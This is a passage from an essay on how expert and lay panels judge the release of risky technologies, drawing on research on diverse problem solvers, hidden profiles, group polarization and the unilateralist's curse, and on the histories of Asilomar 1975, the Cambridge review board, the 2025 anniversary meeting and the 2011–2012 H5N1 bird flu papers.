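Page also studied groups that search for the best solution to a problem, with Lu Hong. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team drawn at random from a pool of intelligent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individual ones. Page later summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". The University of Michigan's announcement of the paper, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, explained that diversity here meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem, which need not follow differences in race, gender or age.

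In Hong and Page's model, a problem is a finite list of possible solutions, one of which is better than all the rest. A problem solver is a fixed rule for moving from any solution to another that is at least as good, or staying put. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

1. Every solver, working alone, fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point.
2. At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
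3. One solver has the best average result.

In Hong and Page's model, solvers in a group take turns, each starting where another got stuck, and stop when none of them can find a better solution. Hong and Page concluded that if enough solvers are drawn at random from a pool with unlimited copies of each, there will be some group size at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers drawn.

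Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, A, B, C and D, in rising order of value. The best solver can move from A to B and from C to D, while a weaker solver can move only from B to C. Starting from A, a hundred copies of the best solver would all get stuck at B. If the best solver works with the weaker one, the best solver gets to B, the weaker one continues to C, and the best solver finishes at D.

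In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move between them without improving anything, and the whole pool may never reach the best solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the error, but Thompson considered the corrected theorem trivial because its assumptions already ensure that the complete pool always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails.

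To show how little remains, she imagined a pool of six solvers and picked from it by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will include the best solver at least fifty times, so the best fifty picked from those rolls are all copies of that solver and do no better than one. The comparison requires groups that are much larger than the pool and made up of exact copies, so it can't be used to choose nine people.

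Hong and Page had also run a simulation, which Thompson repeated. Solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, and each could jump ahead by three fixed distances between 1 and 20. Ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best. But when Thompson assembled groups with the highest possible diversity score, those groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the advantage of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades, and had nothing to do with diversity.

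Two philosophical replies defended Hong and Page against Thompson. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thought she had failed to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though he valued her point about randomness. Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), argued that diversity does explain the simulation when it is measured clearly. Thompson used Hong and Page's diversity score, which rates two solvers with the jumps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as maximally diverse, although they use the same three distances. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, report that the number of different jumps a group can use explains most of the benefit.

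The lists of solvers that Thompson printed support Singer. Her ten best solvers used only 10 of the 20 possible distances, while a random ten used 19. The score she used made the two groups look much closer, at 120 and 131. Singer's reply therefore answers her objection about randomness, but it doesn't make the theorem less trivial or the simulated solvers more like people.

Later work has further narrowed the claim that diversity beats ability. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski repeated the simulations in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega replaced some of the assumptions with ones he considered more realistic, such as forbidding copies of the same problem solver, and derived a theorem in which ability beats diversity. Hankins and colleagues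 still found that diverse teams tend to do better in the model, even with miscommunication, but stressed that this holds only if everyone agrees on how good each solution is.

It is still true, as the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson points out in his comments on the debate, that picking the best individuals does not always produce the best team. A weaker member can help by making progress where the stronger ones get stuck. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical problems. For a release panel, this suggests leaving the search for ways around a model's safeguards to people who are good at it, and including a wider range of people when estimating how often someone would use those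 workarounds.

### Why a panel may not use what its members know

The calculations so far assume that the panel uses every member's judgment. In a discussion, members can also share their reasons and information, which should help a mixed group most because its members have more to tell one another. Psychologists have found that groups often fail to share them.

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. They wrote the descriptions so that one candidate was clearly the best. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only a few of that candidate's good points, although the four members together had them all. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Most members started out preferring another candidate,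 and the discussion didn't bring out enough of the missing facts to change their minds.

Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when no member can see the best answer until the group combines what its members know. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unique information tended to make better decisions.

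These experiments were designed to make the first impression wrong, so they can't show how often real panels fail this way. Many used students with no stake in the result. But adding one outsider to a release panel could easily create a hidden profile. Suppose eight specialists have read the same encouraging test results, and the ninth member, who runs a small waterworks, knows that utilities like hers take a year to repair their software. If she mentions this once and the others go back to discussing the tests, the panel has gained almost nothing from including her. *Quality of group decisions by board members* describes the same danger for company boards, where members tend to stay with whatever most of them preferred before the meeting.

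Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, write that a group must discuss and process information thoroughly, without favouring some of it, to do better than its members could alone. One way to counter such favouritism is to have a devil's advocate argue against the favoured option. In an experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover.

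Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already favour, an effect known as group polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman tested this by asking more than 500 six-person mock juries to decide on punishment in injury cases. Each juror recorded a judgment alone before the jury deliberated. Deliberation tended to make the punishment more severe when jurors initially favoured a severe one, and milder when they favoured a mild one. In 27% of the juries that awarded money, the award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had chosen alone. There is no correct sum to compare these awards with, so the experiment doesn't show that deliberation made the juries less accurate.

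Researchers have also run experiments on whether groups take more risk than individuals. After five decades of mixed findings, *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found an overall tendency toward more risk. This average may matter less to a release panel than which way its members already lean. If nine people from one field all begin mildly in favour of release, they will mostly hear arguments for it, and may finish more confident without learning anything new about the danger.

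### When any one actor can release

A panel's average judgment matters little when the most permissive of several laboratories can decide for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every actor is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

If each of N actors has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

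1 − (1 − p)^N.

If any one of ten actors can release a harmful technology, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that it is released is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Adding independent judges makes a majority vote more accurate, but here it makes a mistake more likely because the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the technology's value instead of the average one.

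The opposite problem appears when any one actor can stop a release. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe technology to be dangerous, at least one of them will block it 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. A majority vote avoids both problems when errors are independent, but not when the same evidence misleads everyone. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that all ten judges together mistake a harmful technology for a safe one 4% of the time, and that otherwise each makes an independent mistake about 1% of the time, so each judge is still wrong in 5% of cases.

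| Rule for ten judges | Harmful technology released, independent errors | Safe technology blocked, independent errors | Harmful technology released, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 40% | Almost never | 14% |
| At least six must approve | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 | 4% |
| Any one can veto | Almost never | 40% | 4% |

When panel members partly share the same errors, a veto is no safer than a majority vote, because nobody sees a reason to use it. Replacing some of the ten with people who rely on different evidence would reduce that 4% more than changing the voting rule would. A member with different evidence could use a veto to stop a mistake that the majority misses, but could also block a safe release alone.

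Actors who cannot hold a vote can still reduce the unilateralist's curse by becoming more cautious. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem. The winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, the value of an initiative and the error in each actor's estimate both have a variance of 1. An actor deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

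An obvious objection is that progress has often depended on people who acted without their colleagues' approval. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear whether more conformity would have improved history. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse happened to correct for this. Their argument is strongest for irreversible releases.

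They also consider who should vote. The simplest answer is everyone who could carry out the release, because they are easy to identify and are the ones who must accept the result. But some laboratories may be unable to release a dangerous technology because they judged it too risky to develop. A vote limited to the laboratories that developed it would leave out much of the opposition and make the technology look safer than a wider group would have judged it.

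## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: scientists at Asilomar and residents in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows easily in a laboratory and also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing such an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to warn him against putting such a virus into a bacterium that lives in people, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

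By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made joining DNA easy, so even if one laboratory held back, any other that thought the risk small could go ahead. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had discussed them. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host.

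Two groups then considered whether recombinant DNA research should continue. About 130 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Eighteen months later the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked nine of its residents the same question. Both groups decided that the research could proceed with precautions.

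### Who came to Asilomar

Berg asked for suggestions but decided the guest list himself, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, from 1975 to 1981. He was responsible for the federal rules that grew out of the conference, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

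In their report to the National Academy of Sciences, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote that they had invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning the research, and experts on its hazards. They counted 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Other accounts put the number of journalists at 16. All the journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the conference was over.

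Four of the guests were lawyers. One, the law professor Roger Dworkin, later wrote the most useful outsider's account, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), in which he calculated that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one. Another, Daniel Singer, was married to Maxine Singer, an organiser of the conference.

The sharpest critics of the research stayed away from Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter insisting on public participation and a longer pause. Berg had invited at least one of the signatories, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. Dworkin thought staying away was the critics' only practical choice, since attending would have lent moral weight to a decision they expected to go against them. The participants received the letter on the third day but never formally discussed it. The participants'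 near-unanimity at the end is less impressive given the critics' absence.

### Reaching agreement in three and a half days

The biologist David Baltimore opened the conference by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Three working groups were supposed to draft proposals beforehand. The group on animal viruses misunderstood the schedule and wrote its draft the night before the first session. The group wanted most experiments to resume under the existing rules for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, would not sign, and added a page asking for these experiments to wait until researchers had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group issued a revised version that was somewhat closer to his position.

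The best idea of the week came from specialists. Until then, most of the discussion had been about containing dangerous organisms with better rooms and equipment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, urged his colleagues to also weaken the organisms so that they would die if they escaped. Several experts on a virus that infects bacteria worked late that night and had a design for a safer version by morning. A panel of laypeople might have asked for something similar but could not have designed it.

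The final vote was much less orderly. The organising committee spent most of the last night writing a statement of about 2,500 words, which participants received at 8:30 in the morning and had to settle by noon. They debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. Participants proposed amendments so quickly that Dworkin could hardly write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting.

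As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole document. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, objected that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against, including Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson. Watson had signed the letter asking for the pause but now wanted to end it without the proposed strict rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, later explained that he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

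The committee rewrote the statement after the participants had gone home. The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out four levels of containment:

| Estimated risk | Main laboratory precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
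| Moderate | Gloves, and lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air flows in rather than out |
| High | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of everything that leaves, including air |

The statement also called for weakened host organisms in riskier work, and it ruled out some experiments for the time being, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The conference had no legal power, but the day after it ended, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

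### What a shared field made easier and what it hid

The participants could move so fast because they agreed on what they were discussing. They all knew what a plasmid was (a small loop of DNA that bacteria can exchange), and they had one practical question, how to do these experiments without letting anything dangerous out. They still had professional rivalries, and virologists, plasmid researchers and others each feared that people outside their field would restrict their work more than anyone else's. But these disagreements were about how to classify experiments, and people with similar training could settle them, or at least vote on them, in a morning.

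The chairs kept the discussion to this narrow question. Dworkin recalled that they ignored points of public policy from the audience, or ruled them out of order, until Wednesday night, when the lawyers would speak. Three of the four lawyers then had 20 minutes each. The fourth, Harold Green, had spoken briefly on Monday.

That evening, Dworkin told the scientists that they might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone. Any lawyer would have considered this obvious, but it shocked them. Several of the drafters told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced the statement. This is good evidence that even a few outsiders can change a narrow panel's decision. It is less clear that the lawyers improved the panel's reasoning. Two of the others had told the scientists that the public would have to have a say, but the scientists reacted most strongly to the threat of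 lawsuits.

Asilomar also lacked some of the specialists it needed. Anderson asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Molecular biologists knew how to build a recombinant organism, but predicting whether it could survive in a gut and spread between people required experience with infectious disease. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, also felt the lack of ecologists. Both complained that the panel was too narrow even for technical deliberation, a problem that adding only laypeople would not have solved.

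The participants did receive some of the missing knowledge. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's long report contained relevant calculations. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Experts did not use similar reasoning to dismiss the fear that K-12 would turn into a dangerous germ until a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts.

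The organisers also left out biological weapons, which many people thought an international treaty had dealt with, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. Probably no panel could have discovered this by talking, but if the conference had discussed weapons, participants might at least have asked whether the treaty was enough.

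The organisers also set aside the genetic alteration of human beings. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". The third omission was money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were secretly seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb believes that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

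### The critics and Berg's defence

Later in 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, who led the Senate's work on health, praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their research but complained that they had imposed and lifted the pause on their own. In his view they had made public policy in private. The charge of secrecy is only partly fair, since the organisers had let in reporters from the *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*. But readers learned what had happened only after the vote, when they could no longer influence it.

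Alexander Capron, another of the four lawyers, had told the scientists directly that they were avoiding the policy questions. In 2001, he and Renie Schapiro published *Remember Asilomar?*, an article that questioned whether a meeting about laboratory safety deserved its reputation as a model of ethical responsibility. The scholar Benjamin Hurlbut has since argued that this reputation is itself harmful, because people who remember Asilomar as a success come to expect scientists to announce which problems a new technology raises and everyone else to respond afterwards.

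Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and democracy, makes a related point in an interview that Civil Beat quotes. She says a society that fails to ask the questions people care about will not get the right answers, whatever the science shows. In the same article, Scheufele, Brossard and Newman apply this to Asilomar. They think wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and that patients might then have avoided the very high price of recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease. The claim about the agenda is plausible, particularly given the patent, but too much happened over the next half century for anyone to know whether a discussion in 1975 would have changed drug prices.

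Berg defended the narrow agenda, arguing that safety was the urgent question and that the participants had little enough time for it. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he also doubted that a similar meeting could deal with later controversies in biology, where people's financial interests, religious beliefs and moral convictions conflict. He expected it to end in acrimony and stalemate. Even Sheldon Krimsky, a critic who wanted the organisers to seek nominations from health, environmental and workers' organisations, admitted that doing so would have risked losing control of the issues.

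Berg's argument is convincing as long as the conference was giving technical advice, since a group can reasonably answer one question and leave others to somebody else. But the participants also voted to end the pause, which assumed that the research was worth some risk, and nobody else considered whether it was before the NIH adopted the conference's rules. Dworkin noted that nobody raised the possibility of not doing the research at all.

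### Nine residents of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment in the NIH's new guidelines. Some Harvard biologists objected. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been quarrelling with the university for years. The city council held two public hearings, and both ran past midnight.

*The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), an episode of the Distillations podcast, includes recordings of the councillors questioning the scientists. Vellucci asked for a "100% certain guarantee" that the experiments carried no risk. He was in effect demanding zero risk, a standard no useful technology could meet. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist whose work was at stake, said that no recombinant experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. The councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one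 did. Ptashne replied that this was extremely unlikely and that the risks were smaller than those of crossing the street. Clem told him he had not answered the question.

Clem decided he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the scientists had written their rules. He asked Maxine Singer, who had come to defend the guidelines, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. He meant that people with an interest in an activity should not also regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the research, told the councillors that choosing a pipette was a scientific issue but deciding whether to go ahead was not.

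Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that after the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also voted for a review board. The City of Cambridge (1976) let its manager, James Sullivan, choose the members, and he explained his choice in a memo. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the scientists themselves disagreed, and he doubted he could find well-informed ones who had not already made up their minds.

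Sullivan chose nine residents, whom he called laymen, and Cramer listed their occupations in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. The city's health commissioner chaired the panel. The other members were a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and social worker, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee, and Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them did biological research, but the doctor specialized in one of the harms under discussion and so had the kind of experience Anderson had found scarce at Asilomar.

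The members met twice a week for four months and ran their sessions like a jury, hearing scientists argue both sides, according to Cambridge Day (2026). *Testing 'God's Law'*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They could also hire consultants and demand laboratory plans, so they did not have to rely on what the two sides chose to tell them. According to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had the more polished argument. That is a danger of the jury format, although the supporters also had the existing data on their side.

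### How the residents changed the rules

The board unanimously recommended letting P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make nearly all of the board's proposals law. Vellucci voted in favour, though he had not received the guarantee he wanted.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 containment. At P3, researchers had to use a specially weakened strain of *E. coli* and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics. A new city committee had to approve any NIH decision to lower an experiment's containment level before it applied in Cambridge. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could shut their laboratories.

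Several of Cambridge's additions concerned laboratory workers. Institutions had to train all staff, investigate unusual illnesses among them and try to check whether experimental bacteria were surviving in their intestines. The universities' safety committees had to include laboratory technicians, giving them a way to object, and at least one community member from outside the institution. At the hearings King had said that people got sick in MIT's laboratories, and members of Vellucci's family had worked at Harvard, some of them washing glassware. The Asilomar statement was also meant to protect laboratory workers, but it was written mostly by people who ran the laboratories.

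| | Asilomar | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Berg | The city manager |
| Members | About 130 scientists and four lawyers | Nine residents, one of them an infectious-disease doctor |
| Question | Which experiments could resume, and with what precautions | Whether P3 research could harm public health in the city |
| Time | Three and a half days | About 100 hours over four months |
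| Final vote | Four or five against | Unanimous |
| Result | Interim rules for federally funded laboratories | A law covering every laboratory in the city |

The board started from federal safety guidelines that had developed out of the Asilomar statement. Without them, nine residents could hardly have worked out in four months how to contain a recombinant bacterium, so Cambridge does not prove that a broader panel can do the specialists' work.

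The board's question was almost as narrow as the one at Asilomar. Sullivan had asked about public health in Cambridge, so the board's remit also excluded weapons, patents and the alteration of human beings. Including different people changed the precautions and made the result easier to accept, but it didn't by itself widen the subject, because whoever writes a panel's instructions can exclude a question as effectively as whoever picks its members.

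Scientists on both sides respected the result. The Harvard Crimson reported praise for the board from George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and from Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with him about it. Wald's praise is notable because the board had decided against his position. Fredrickson describes five years of hearings, lawsuits and proposed laws after Asilomar. The comparison slightly favors Cambridge, since the board had to satisfy one city and the conference's rules affected the whole country.

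In 1980 the council called on the board again, asking its members to study commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA, as McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. Biogen, an early genetic engineering company, opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, says that clear rules were part of the attraction. Being near Harvard and MIT presumably mattered more, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

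### Outsiders on the federal committee

The NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974 to advise on the science, and nearly all of its first members were scientists. Before Fredrickson issued the guidelines in 1976, he also took the draft to another advisory group whose members, according to the NIH, represented law and ethics as well as science. At that stage, outsiders could comment on the finished proposal but had little part in writing it.

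In December 1978, Joseph Califano, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged the committee to 25 members and reserved seats for people with backgrounds in fields such as law, ethics and public health. Krimsky, who had recently served on the Cambridge board, joined the committee. The revised guidelines also required every institution's safety committee to include outside members, as Cambridge had done the year before. Such committees still have community members today.

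It is difficult to credit the public members with particular decisions. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially in the same month that Califano widened the committee, and kept relaxing them afterwards, so the new members did not turn the committee against the research. They may have made the relaxation more acceptable to critics, but the evidence from Falmouth had already given the NIH good scientific reasons for it.

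The committee's subject matter changed more visibly than its votes. In the 1980s it took up the use of recombinant DNA in human patients, one of the topics that the organisers of Asilomar had set aside. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist, chaired the group that drew up the questions researchers would have to answer before such an experiment. By February 1990 the full committee was considering whether to extend a trial that put a recombinant gene into cancer patients as a marker. Some of this would have happened without public members, because gene therapy was becoming technically possible and somebody had to review it, but a committee of only molecular biologists would have been poorly equipped to do so.

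### Why the safety record cannot grade the panels

The accidents that people feared in the 1970s did not happen. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else, and doctors now treat diabetes with insulin from genetically engineered microbes. This outcome is consistent with the view of both the Asilomar scientists and the Cambridge residents that the work could go ahead, but it does not prove that either group was right.

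The record shows that the technology was much safer than many people feared. It can't show which panel deliberated better, because both reached much the same decision, or that the precautions were necessary. There might have been no accidents even if the conference had ended the pause without any rules, as Watson wanted. A permanent ban on the research would certainly have prevented accidents, but the world would have lost the insulin made with recombinant DNA.

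A good outcome is weak evidence of good judgment, even when panels disagree. If a careless panel approves a technology with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, nine times out of ten there will be no disaster and the panel will look wise. Fredrickson therefore wants to assess Asilomar without counting either the absence of accidents or the benefits of the research, and to judge the participants by what they could have known in 1975.

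By that standard, the conference did well at finding practical precautions despite real ignorance, but less well at using evidence that its own members had brought. Some of its rules proved stricter than necessary and forced researchers into scarce high-containment laboratories. This was a minor drawback, because the NIH could relax the rules later and did, whereas nobody could have recalled an organism that had spread. The Cambridge board spent more time hearing evidence and listened to opponents of the research, but its task was easier because it had another 18 months of research and a set of federal rules to draw on.

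### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar for a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar. The organisers, the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy, wanted a broader group than the original meeting's guests, who had been almost entirely white and mostly male. Cobb, who took part in 2025, says they deliberately sought to include women, social scientists, policymakers, and researchers from China and the Global South. One in five participants was a younger researcher. Campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, members of Indigenous communities, artists and a ballet company also attended.

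Inviting a wider range of people did not satisfy everyone or give the meeting a mandate from those who were not invited. ISAAA AfriCenter published an account by a participant who described being one of the few Africans there. While the meeting was still going on, civil society groups and academics issued an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce, as reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

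The organisers divided the discussion into five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and public involvement. One group discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left out viruses that infect humans, but within a month of its publication a user had added such data and posted the altered model online.

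The meeting reached no single conclusion. Participants drafted nearly 30 statements and spent about three months revising them online. They called the statements "entreaties", partly so that people could sign without agreeing with every word, and published any that at least 10% of the roughly 300 participants endorsed. Twenty-seven met that threshold. The two on using genetic engineering in conservation only set out the arguments on each side and expressed hope for future agreement.

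This looks like the stalemate that Berg had predicted, but the two conferences differed in more than their membership. The 1975 conference had one question to settle, a pause to end and a noon deadline, whereas the second covered five large themes and nobody was waiting for a decision. The Cambridge board had shown that people from different backgrounds could agree unanimously when they had a specific question and enough time, although nine people can agree more easily than 300.

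A broader membership did not guarantee a complete agenda either. The organisers had explicitly raised research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, but Cobb reports that the meeting hardly discussed it. Some participants belonged to groups critical of gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. By Cobb's account, the meeting did not debate gene drives or take up the genetic modification of human embryos, which the original organisers had also left out half a century earlier.

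## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: one question, several panels

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. H5N1 had rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Flu affects ferrets and humans in somewhat similar ways, so the experiments suggested that the virus might one day cause a pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

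Over about six months, three meetings considered whether the journals should publish the papers in full. A US board advised the journals to withhold the details, an international meeting preferred full publication, and the US board then met again and recommended publishing both papers. The meetings are a poor test of whether a panel's membership determines its advice, because almost everything else changed too, though few historical cases come closer to an experiment on the question.

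### The US board's first advice

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) grew out of a 2004 report that listed seven kinds of experiment needing close scrutiny, such as making a pathogen more virulent. The NIH swore in its first 23 members in 2005 and managed the board from then on, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The NIH had also funded both of the bird flu studies that the board judged. If this biased the board towards publication, the bias did not show in its first advice.

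In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The US government passed it on to the authors and editors, and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article in which 22 board members explained their reasoning. Sixteen of them listed a university or medical school as their address. The rest worked for organisations such as a biodefence institute, a health foundation and GE Healthcare. One member, Susan Ehrlich, was a retired judge, so the board was not entirely specialists.

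The members wrote that the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. They compared the moment to Asilomar and argued that the future direction of the life sciences was too important to leave to small parts of government, science or society. They wanted a quick international discussion among many kinds of people, but they had already given their own advice on the two papers. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause the most worrying experiments for 60 days while that discussion took place.

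### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a two-day meeting in February for people with "direct involvement or knowledge", according to the announcement in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012). CIDRAP's *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012) described the 22 people invited. They included both lead authors, editors from both journals, and Anthony Fauci, the NIH official whose institute had funded the studies, so at least five of the 22 had a direct interest in the papers. The others included heads of flu laboratories, health officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and China, and Jerome Singh, a South African specialist in ethics and law. Paul Keim, the US board's acting chair, also attended.

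The participants read the full and redacted papers under tight security and heard from the authors. The WHO asked them to find practical solutions for handling the findings and the altered viruses, and to leave the wider social questions for later. They concluded the results would help health agencies spot dangerous strains early. They also considered giving the details only to approved readers, but agreed that nobody could quickly set up a secure way to do this across many countries. Some thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed.

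The meeting therefore preferred full publication, after a delay for a safety review and a campaign to explain the work to the public. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Keim and Fauci did not support full publication. If interests decide votes, Fauci might have been expected to support it, since his institute had paid for the research. But he also worked for a government that had just accepted the board's advice to withhold the details.

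### The US board meets again

The authors revised their papers, and the US government called the board back on March 29 and 30. This time the members also had unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in the wild, a classified security briefing, and a chance to question the authors. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

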